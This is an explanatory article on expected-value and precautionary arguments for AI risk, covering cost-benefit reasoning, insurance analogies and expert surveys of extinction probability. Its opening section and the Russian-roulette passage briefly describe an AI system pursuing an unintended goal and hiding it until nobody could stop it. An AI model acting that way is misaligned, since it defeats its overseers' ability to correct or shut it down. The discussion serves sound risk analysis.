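# Expected-value and precautionary arguments for taking AI risk seriously

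## What is the argument from a modest chance of catastrophe?

According to the expected-value argument, people should put major effort into preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), even an unlikely one, because the loss would be so great. Precautionary arguments lead to similar advice without needing a trusted estimate of the probability. Philosophers, economists and one American judge worked out much of the reasoning behind both kinds of argument when considering asteroids, nuclear war and particle accelerators, and others later applied it to AI.

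The catastrophe people have in mind is usually a loss of control over AI systems. Developers train these systems by scoring their outputs, and *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, by Shulman and Thornley, describes how this training can give a system a goal its developers never intended. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model still headed right. Mistakes like this do little harm while people can correct a system or switch it off. A much more capable system might have reason to hide its goal until nobody could stop it. People disagree about how likely this is, and published estimates range from zero to well above 10%.

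An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Shulman and Thornley note that a collapse from which humanity recovers does not count, even if the recovery takes many millennia. The informal term p(doom) refers to a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

### The premises

The argument relies on an action's *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, which has an expected value of 100 lives and so beats saving one life for certain.

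1. There is a non-negligible probability, p, that AI will cause a catastrophe.
2. The loss from the catastrophe, L, would be vast.
3. Some available action would lower the probability by an amount d, at a cost C.
4. An action is worth taking if its expected benefit is greater than its cost.
5. So if d × L is greater than C, people should take the action.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and some programme lowers its probability by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. The programme then saves 800,000 lives in expectation (8 billion divided by 10,000). This figure is an average over possible outcomes. The programme has a one in 10,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise has no effect on whether the catastrophe happens. If it cost $8 billion, that would be $10,000 per expected life saved, far below the several million dollars that US agencies use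 as the value of a statistical life (the amount they put on preventing one expected death).

Premise 4 is cruder than the rule economists usually use, *expected utility*, which replaces the amount of money or the number of lives in each outcome with a measure of how much that outcome matters to the person choosing. This allows for *risk aversion*, which means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same expected value. Someone whose utility is the square root of her winnings would swap an even chance of $1,000 or nothing for a sure $250, although the gamble's expected value is $500. Risk aversion over how the world turns out tends to strengthen the case for prevention, since the catastrophe is the gamble's bad outcome. But a donor who dislikes the risk of having achieved nothing may prefer to save the one certain life in Coleman and colleagues' example.

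### Why the reduction matters more than the risk

The expected saving is 800,000 lives whether the programme cuts the risk from 5% to 4.99% or from 50% to 49.99%, because L is multiplied by d, the risk reduction. The overall probability, p, matters only as a limit on d, because no action can remove more risk than there is. A large p × L is therefore not in itself a reason to spend, though people often treat it as one. Beckstead, Singer and Wage distinguish how bad a risk is from whether to act on it. They measure how bad a risk is by multiplying the probability of the outcome by its badness, and say that no sane person would ignore a one-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor. Their advice to act, however, covers risks that people can reduce at an acceptable cost.

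One way to estimate d is to multiply p by the share of the risk that an action removes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) do this for engineered and natural disease in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. In one of their models, the expected number of extinction events over a century is between 0.0005 and 0.02, and they assume that spending $250 billion would remove 1% of that risk. So d is between five in a million and two in 10,000. With 10¹⁶ life-years at stake, each life-year saved costs between 12.5 cents and $5. They also consider an ordinary biological disaster, which happens about once a century and kills 10,000 to 100,000 people. The same money would remove 20% of that risk, which makes d far larger, but each life-year saved would cost $250,000 or more because L is so much smaller.

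Richard Posner's work shows that confusing p with d has practical consequences. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes. He divided society's annual spending on preventing a disaster by the loss it would cause, which gives the annual probability that would justify the spending. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) examines this method in detail. Posner valued the loss from an asteroid strike that ended humanity at $600 trillion: 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at a deliberately low $50,000 each. Spending on the asteroid threat was about $4 million a year, which implied a probability on the order of one in 100 million, close to the scientific estimates. A two-kilometre asteroid would kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at a more conventional $2 million a life. The same spending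 then implied a probability of about one in 800 million, but the actual estimate was about one in 250,000. Posner concluded that society should spend more.

Posner's method descends from the Hand rule in American negligence law, under which a person is liable for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss. Parson objects that Posner compares spending with the whole expected loss and ignores how far the spending reduces it. Suppose that spending E lowers the probability of catastrophe to P = k/Eᵃ, where k is a constant and a measures how well the spending works. If L is the size of the loss, the sum of spending and expected loss, E + P × L, is lowest when E = a × P × L. Posner's comparison therefore gives the right amount only if a equals 1. If spending does almost nothing, a is close to zero, and so is the right amount to spend, however terrible the danger. Parson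 grants that Posner wanted only order-of-magnitude comparisons, and for the two-kilometre asteroid the gap between spending and expected loss is so wide that the objection barely affects the conclusion. The objection is stronger for AI, because nobody knows the value of a.

Shulman and Thornley illustrate what a claim about d means. They propose a package of US government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and claim that over a decade it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They picture a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and vary in everything we don't, in proportion to the evidence, and claim that the package would prevent such a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. They call this a low bar, and perhaps it is, but they admit that they lack the space to defend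 it fully. Their estimate is a judgement about all three dangers together. Estimating d for AI alone would require judging both how dangerous AI is and which safety measures work.

Most of the public seems to accept the premises without drawing the conclusion. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about human extinction from any cause. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5%, and 92% thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly. But the median respondent also said the probability would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. In another sample, extinction ranked sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In the researchers' experiment with 568 people, a 10-to-15-minute training course in expected-value reasoning did not change what participants prioritized.

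This is not necessarily a failure to multiply. "Highest priority" is a much stronger conclusion than "worth its cost", because it requires that a dollar spent against extinction do more than a dollar spent on hospitals. Someone who puts p at 5% can consistently doubt that if she thinks d is tiny.

### People alive now and people not yet born

The size of L depends on whose lives count. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing everyone would also end a history that might last another billion years. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, point out that going from peace to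 the 99% war is the greater loss if only the current generation counts, while going from 99% to 100% is the greater loss if all generations count equally.

On a simple *person-affecting view*, only the interests of people who already exist count, so L is large but bounded. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives a deliberately rough estimate of the loss. With a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years, 7.6 billion people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total. Lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save about 25 million life-years in expectation. Shulman and Thornley rest their whole case on the interests of existing people, arguing that governments should do much more about catastrophic risk even if future generations do not matter at all.

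*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future, including people not yet born, are a leading moral priority. When longtermists assess the harm of extinction, they also count the lives it would prevent. The astronomer Carl Sagan had already estimated this number when writing about nuclear winter, in a passage quoted on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Assuming a steady population, lifetimes of about 100 years and ten million more years of humanity, he calculated that some 500 trillion people were yet to come. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) argues that even if the probability of extinction may be very low, the expected value of preventing it could still be high, since it represents the value of all future human lives. The paper uses asteroids as its worked example.

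The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. He also supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. An action that lowered the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would therefore be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million, lives in expectation. This is his most conservative figure, since it leaves out settlement in space and minds that run on computers.

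From this, Bostrom drew a rule of thumb he named maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. When L is large enough to outweigh everything else, ranking actions by d × L is the same as ranking them by d.

The two versions give very different values for the same programme. The programme that saved 800,000 present lives would save a trillion lives on Bostrom's figures, over a million times as many, so it would be worth spending a million times as much on. Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument "overshoots" for this reason. A government that acted on it would have grounds to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for very small reductions in risk, and would be voted out. This is an objection to using the argument to guide democratic governments, and it leaves open whether the argument is sound.

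Other critics dispute the premises. Economists commonly discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year, and if that applies to lives as well as money, most of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives count for almost nothing. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, thinks this is a reason to distrust such discounting. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), he observes that at 5% a year, one life today would be worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. According to a forum summary of their chapter, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, Alexandrie and Eden accept that good lives count equally whenever they occur and that most of them lie in the far future, but deny that preventing extinction is uniquely cost-effective. Bed nets also change how many people exist, and on standard models of population such effects can last.

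Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) brought the longtermist version to a wide readership. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, says the book bases its case for prevention on the moral value that would be lost with humanity's long-term future. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the chance of one from AI, the largest source of risk, at about 10%. In 2004, Posner had set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat.

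### The precautionary form

All of these calculations need a value for d, but there is no long record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when nobody can specify the probabilities the way an insurer can for house fires. Leigh concedes that this uncertainty makes expected value harder to apply, but he would still use cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss.

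People who argue from precaution drop the multiplication. They start from a serious harm that present evidence does not rule out, and conclude that we should protect against it before it is proven. Versions of the argument differ on how strong the evidence must be and how much protection it warrants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued roughly this way in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported, in which he called even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction unacceptable. He treats the 1% as a limit that nobody should cross, without multiplying it by anything or giving figures for how far a given measure would lower it or what the measure would cost.

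Bostrom's account of probability leaves less room for such a move. He defines the probability of a catastrophe as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available, and an observer can have a degree of belief however thin the evidence is. In his example, even an empty cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, and it makes sense to stay out if the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit. Ignorance is therefore already part of p, and the disagreement is over whether a probability based on so little evidence can sensibly be multiplied by 8 billion, let alone by 10¹⁶.

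Posner kept the cost-benefit framework but added what he called a "modest version of the precautionary principle", which amounted to leaning toward caution when he estimated the inputs. He argued that because people in rich countries gain little happiness from further consumption, more wealth is unlikely to make up for any increase in catastrophic risk that comes with it. Parson thought this argument might well be correct, but complained that Posner never made clear when he was using it.

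## Do comparisons with insurance and everyday caution hold?

People routinely pay to guard against unlikely losses, for example by insuring their houses against fire and fitting smoke alarms. Advocates of AI safety often ask why humanity should be less careful about AI. Insurance is the most exact of these comparisons because economists can calculate what a cautious person gains from it.

### What a homeowner will pay

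Suppose a homeowner has $350,000, including a $300,000 house, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that fire destroys the house. Her expected loss is $300 a year. An insurer must charge more than that to cover its costs, so an owner who considered only expected money would not buy insurance.

Suppose her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Without insurance, her expected utility is 0.999 × ln(350,000) + 0.001 × ln(50,000). The most she would pay for full cover is the premium P that makes ln(350,000 − P) equal to that sum. A fire would leave her with one-seventh of her wealth, so P = 350,000 × (1 − (1/7)^0.001), or about $680, which is more than twice her expected loss.

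The gap between her $300 expected loss and the $680 she would pay for insurance depends on how much of her wealth is at stake. If the fire threatened only a $30,000 garage, her expected loss would be $30 and she would pay about $31. Insurance is worth a large mark-up only against losses that come close to ruin, as an AI catastrophe would.

### Insurance and prevention

Fire insurance compensates the owner after a fire but does nothing to prevent one. It depends on somebody outside the disaster being able to pay, and after human extinction nobody could pay or collect. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) credit the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker (1972) with distinguishing insurance from two other ways of handling a loss, and they extend the distinction to whole countries. *Market insurance* spreads the cost of a loss among other people, *self-insurance* reduces the size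 of the loss, as sprinklers do, and *self-protection* reduces its probability, as safer wiring does.

Most work on AI risk is self-protection. Researchers try to make a catastrophe less likely by training systems to keep to their developers' intentions, or by testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Food reserves, or power grids that engineers can run by hand, would be self-insurance. They might save many lives in a limited disaster but few in one that threatened everyone.

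A more risk-averse owner will pay more for market insurance and spend more on self-insurance, but Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1984) that she will not necessarily spend more on self-protection, such as safer wiring. Similarly, a society's caution does not by itself imply that it should spend more on AI safety than expected value recommends. The owner pays for the wiring whether or not the house burns. If it burns anyway, she has lost both the house and the money she spent on the wiring, so her worst outcome is slightly worse than before, and a more risk-averse person minds that outcome more.

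Risk aversion can raise or lower what someone will pay to make a loss less likely. Suppose the owner could halve her risk, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Someone interested only in expected money would pay $150 for this, while the owner with logarithmic utility would pay about $340. Now suppose the house is in the path of a wildfire, and clearing the brush would cut the chance of losing it from 90% to 80%. The first person would pay $30,000. The owner would pay only about $10,500, because she will probably lose the house anyway, and each dollar she has left will then matter more to her. Hofmann, in *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving*, finds that when people can also save, greater risk aversion still raises self-protection only if the loss is improbable enough.

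How much of this carries over to AI depends on the catastrophe. Survivors of a disaster that left the world poor would, like the owner after the wildfire, lack the money already spent on prevention that failed. Extinction would leave nobody to miss the money, so Dionne and Eeckhoudt's reason for spending less on prevention would not apply. Even so, nobody can apply the homeowner's mark-up, $680 on an expected loss of $300, to a safety budget. She knows how often houses burn and her insurer is bound to pay, whereas a government that funds safety research has no known frequency of catastrophe to work from and no guarantee that the research will succeed.

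### The aeroplane

Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made a popular comparison in a 2023 television interview summarized in the forum post *Video Link*. He asked viewers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance of a crash that would kill everyone. The interviewer replied that they would not board.

The figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them replied, some only in part. When asked about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and the rest gave a lower chance. The comparison therefore relies on answers from at most 17% of the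 researchers contacted, and most of those who answered were not the builders of any particular system.

A critical article, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, complains of a response rate of only 4%. But that rate belongs to a narrower question, explicitly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, which AI Impacts put to only some respondents and which had a median answer of 10%. On a similar question, 149 people gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that every respondent also got a question about extremely bad outcomes, and Raskin's wording matches that one. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* adds that the group usually offered money for completing the survey, to avoid hearing only from people who were already worried. Payment may help, but it cannot show what the other 83% would have answered. (The full results, and how far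 to trust them, come in the next section.)

Halving the figure makes little difference to the comparison. If half the engineers said 10% and the other half were certain the plane was safe, a passenger who trusted them all equally would put the risk at 5%, and she still wouldn't fly. Raskin's example shows that people refuse a deadly risk even when experts disagree and disaster is unlikely.

The airplane comparison also understates how much could be lost by forgoing advanced AI. A passenger who refuses to board loses a trip at most, and can take another flight or stay at home. Someone who thinks advanced AI would cure major diseases has more to lose by forgoing it. But the comparison also understates the problem of consent, since passengers can avoid the danger by not boarding, while people who refuse to use AI are still exposed to whatever its developers do.

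Aviation also has accident rates, which AI catastrophe lacks. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet aviation safety standards, and that, by expert assessments, current AI development is 4,000 times riskier. This compares a rate counted over millions of flights with a set of forecasts. The forecasts could be badly wrong, but even if they overstated the danger a hundredfold, AI would still be 40 times riskier than flying.

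### Russian roulette

One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a player about a 17% chance of death, the same odds that Toby Ord gave for an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century. The comparison is useful mainly for showing that having done well so far does not prove that a risk is small. A player who spins the cylinder before each pull has a (5/6)⁴, or about 48%, chance of surviving four pulls.

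AI development may not resemble repeated pulls of the trigger. The revolver's odds are the same every time, and an empty chamber gives no information about the next spin. Each new generation of AI systems, however, gives people some evidence about how such systems behave and some chance to correct mistakes. That is reassuring only as far as the lessons apply to more capable systems, and people couldn't learn this way from a system that hid its goals until nobody could stop it.

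Russian roulette also has no prize beyond what the players have wagered, so the comparison leaves out the reason people build AI. Bostrom prefers a comparison with risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. However, a roulette player chooses to risk her own life, while developers who accepted a 17% risk of extinction would also be risking everyone else's. In that respect, the roulette comparison understates how objectionable their choice would be.

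### The message from space

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses an analogy to criticize the view that advanced AI is too far off to think about. He asks people to imagine that a superior alien civilization emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply.

Of the three comparisons, the one with the alien message depends least on numbers. Nobody has a record of alien visits from which to calculate how often they happen, and the message doesn't show whether the visitors are friendly, but ignoring it would still be foolish. So people can have good reason to prepare without a trusted estimate of the danger. The comparison doesn't show how much they should spend on preparing.

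The comparison's weak point is the certainty of the arrival. The aliens have announced that they are coming and humanity has no say, whereas people decide whether to build advanced AI, how fast, and with what training. Someone who doubts that such AI will exist within 50 years can agree with Russell about the email and still reject the comparison. People who do expect it have more options than the email's recipients, since they can delay the AI or try to shape it. The story also leaves out the benefits the aliens might bring, such as better medicine.

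### Where private insurance stops

If AI risk resembled fire risk, private insurers could price it, and a developer's premium would reflect how dangerous its systems were. Insurers can price fire risk because house fires are mostly independent. Suppose 100,000 owners like the one above each pay an insurer $400 a year. The insurer collects $40 million and expects 100 fires, costing $30 million. The standard deviation is about 10 fires, so even an unlucky year with 120 fires costs only $36 million.

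Now suppose all the houses have the same faulty boiler, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that they all burn. Each owner's expected loss is still $300. But if the boilers fail, the insurer owes $30 billion, which is 750 years of premiums.

A widely used AI model is something like this boiler, because a defect in it could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the enterprise market for access to large general-purpose models, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for a company that insures AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in AI Central's *The coverage gap*, thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company, but not correlated losses across many policyholders.

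Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s. *Price-Anderson Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the American solution, a 1957 law that caps what the industry must pay for an accident. Each large plant site carries $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers offer. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to a total of about $16.3 billion. Beyond the cap, Congress decides whether to pay more. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in public damages. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not bear the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters answer that the law gives victims a quick and certain source of compensation.

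The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because this scheme exists. Insurers have begun to exclude AI too, but no comparable scheme covers the risk. In 2025 W. R. Berkley introduced what Carrier Management (2026) calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and executive liability. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but told them it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most American commercial insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that by July more insurers were filing to use them. Trout,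 Koyejo and colleagues found that regulators had approved over 80% of such forms.

The retreat is only partial. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, finds that insurers have not widely adopted AI exclusions that would deny cyber cover to the victim of an autonomous attack. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, describes a Munich Re policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients of any insurer that did so to seek cover elsewhere.

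The exclusions do not show that insurers expect a catastrophe, because the lawsuits behind them concern much smaller harms, such as a Minnesota solar company's claim for more than $110 million from Google over a false AI-generated search summary. If a developer succeeded in buying $50 million of cover, that would not show that its systems were safe either, since the insurer would lose at most $50 million however many people died.

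Proposals to extend insurance to larger disasters borrow from the nuclear scheme. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making developers alone liable for certain AI disasters, up to a cap and without proof of fault, and requiring them to carry insurance. He accepts the cap because a developer cannot pay out more than it owns, and because he doubts that liability far above about $200 billion would make anyone more careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that courts and insurers would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

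Insurance can also make disasters more likely. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, noted that insurance usually discourages self-protection when insurers cannot observe it. The government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants had this weakness because officials calculated them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator paid no less for running the plant carefully.

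Even a government insurer could not pay claims after an existential catastrophe. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) therefore proposes charging developers beforehand, with a fee for each large training run. The money would help fund safety research. Trout acknowledges that the fee amounts to a tax on risk. It would give developers a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe, but the government would still have to set the fee from expert estimates of the risk.

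## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and can the estimates be trusted?

Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from almost zero to 100%. Part of this spread comes from differences in the questions. Some are about human extinction within ten years, and others are about extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time. The same person could consistently answer 2% to the first and 20% to the second. Definitions of "catastrophe" vary too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines it by outcomes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks over a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on this scale by 2030 if business continues as usual. But experts disagree widely even when they answer the same question about extinction.

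### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and published the 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before. About 10% answered, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

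The main question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also asked two variants of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Some answers were as high as 100%, while a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

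The median answer to the main question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% about a year later, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling may overstate how much opinion changed, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can then jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their minds. For an "extremely bad" outcome, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports a median of 5% in 2016, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports 2% in a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers.

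*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023 one group of 661 researchers was asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though this is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster and so can't be more likely than all of them together. The change in wording moved the answer by as much as a year of AI progress did, probably because naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

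It is also unclear whom the respondents represent. About 760 people gave 10% or more in the latest survey, less than 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can matter. People who had come to an event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a version of the main question. AI Impacts did not recruit from an audience like that, but nobody knows which way its sample leans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. That optimism could make them either more hopeful or more afraid.

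People who are good at building AI may not be good at judging its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, but their answers aren't an independent check because the models learned from human writing, some of it presumably about these surveys.

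### Forecasters and named researchers

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months trying to change each other's minds. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider it the best exercise of its kind but stress how much the participants still disagreed. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, even though the organizers paid for successful persuasion.

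A later study compared a group of sceptics with a group concerned about AI. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives their estimates as 0.1% and 25% respectively, a 250-fold difference. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics doubted such arguments and thought sweeping changes usually come slowly. New facts about AI may not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about how to reason.

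The gap matters less for some decisions than its size suggests. Suppose a programme costs $8 billion and would remove 1% of whatever risk there is. On the concerned group's estimate, it would lower the probability of extinction by 0.25 percentage points and save an expected 20 million of the 8 billion people alive. On the sceptics' estimate, it would save an expected 80,000, at $100,000 per life, which is far less than US agencies will pay to save a life. So both groups could support the programme if they agreed that it would remove 1% of the risk.

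The general public's estimates depend even more on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed them examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of people who are uncertain to stay near numbers they have just seen. The lightning example may have lowered the second set of answers, but asking for a percentage may also have raised the first, since people seldom use percentages for anything rarer than 1%.

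The Forecasting Research Institute's newest results include forecasts of harms that are nearer and less severe than catastrophe. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Forecasters also drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Some took it as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and that governments would soon restrict such models, while others thought voluntary restraint would replace government action. The outcomes will give some evidence of who understands AI's effects.

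Several well-known researchers gave personal estimates in 2026. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was not speaking for the company and that he considered the risk from current models low. That same month, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

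Some estimates are higher. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarizes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with current and former employees of the leading laboratories. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not representative, because it approached people it knew, and those with something to say were more likely to agree. A list of public estimates has the same weakness, because a researcher who puts the risk at one in 10,000 has little reason to announce it.

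### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They argue partly from what a government owes the people it restricts and partly from statistics. The statistical argument begins with the ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a skeptic.

Car insurers justify their probability estimates by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. The choice of comparison group (the *reference class*) affects the result, but it might change it by only 20% or so. There is no such group for extinction by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

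A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which people might trust because of her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an ordinary record cannot show whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster,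 but their forecasts differ on only one event in 100, and by less than a percentage point.

A common way to score forecasters is by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If G's lowest forecast is ε, F's average advantage per question is on the order of ε². The effect of luck on an average over N questions shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the advantage to stand out. When ε is 0.01, that means 100 million questions, or on the order of a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

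These numbers depend on the test, however. F and G are forecasting different events, and most of the events aren't rare. Suppose they both answered the same 1,000 questions about events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%. G's forecasts would imply that ten of the events will happen, F's that about five will, and the results would usually favour F. With enough questions about small risks, it is therefore possible to identify a forecaster who habitually exaggerates them. The missing reference class is a more serious problem. An AI catastrophe resembles none of the test questions, so F's success on them would still be weak evidence about her estimate for AI.

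Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People often enter AI research because they believe that AI will change the world, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Putting a number on the risk also doesn't guarantee that listeners will understand it. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term "techno-optimist" for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

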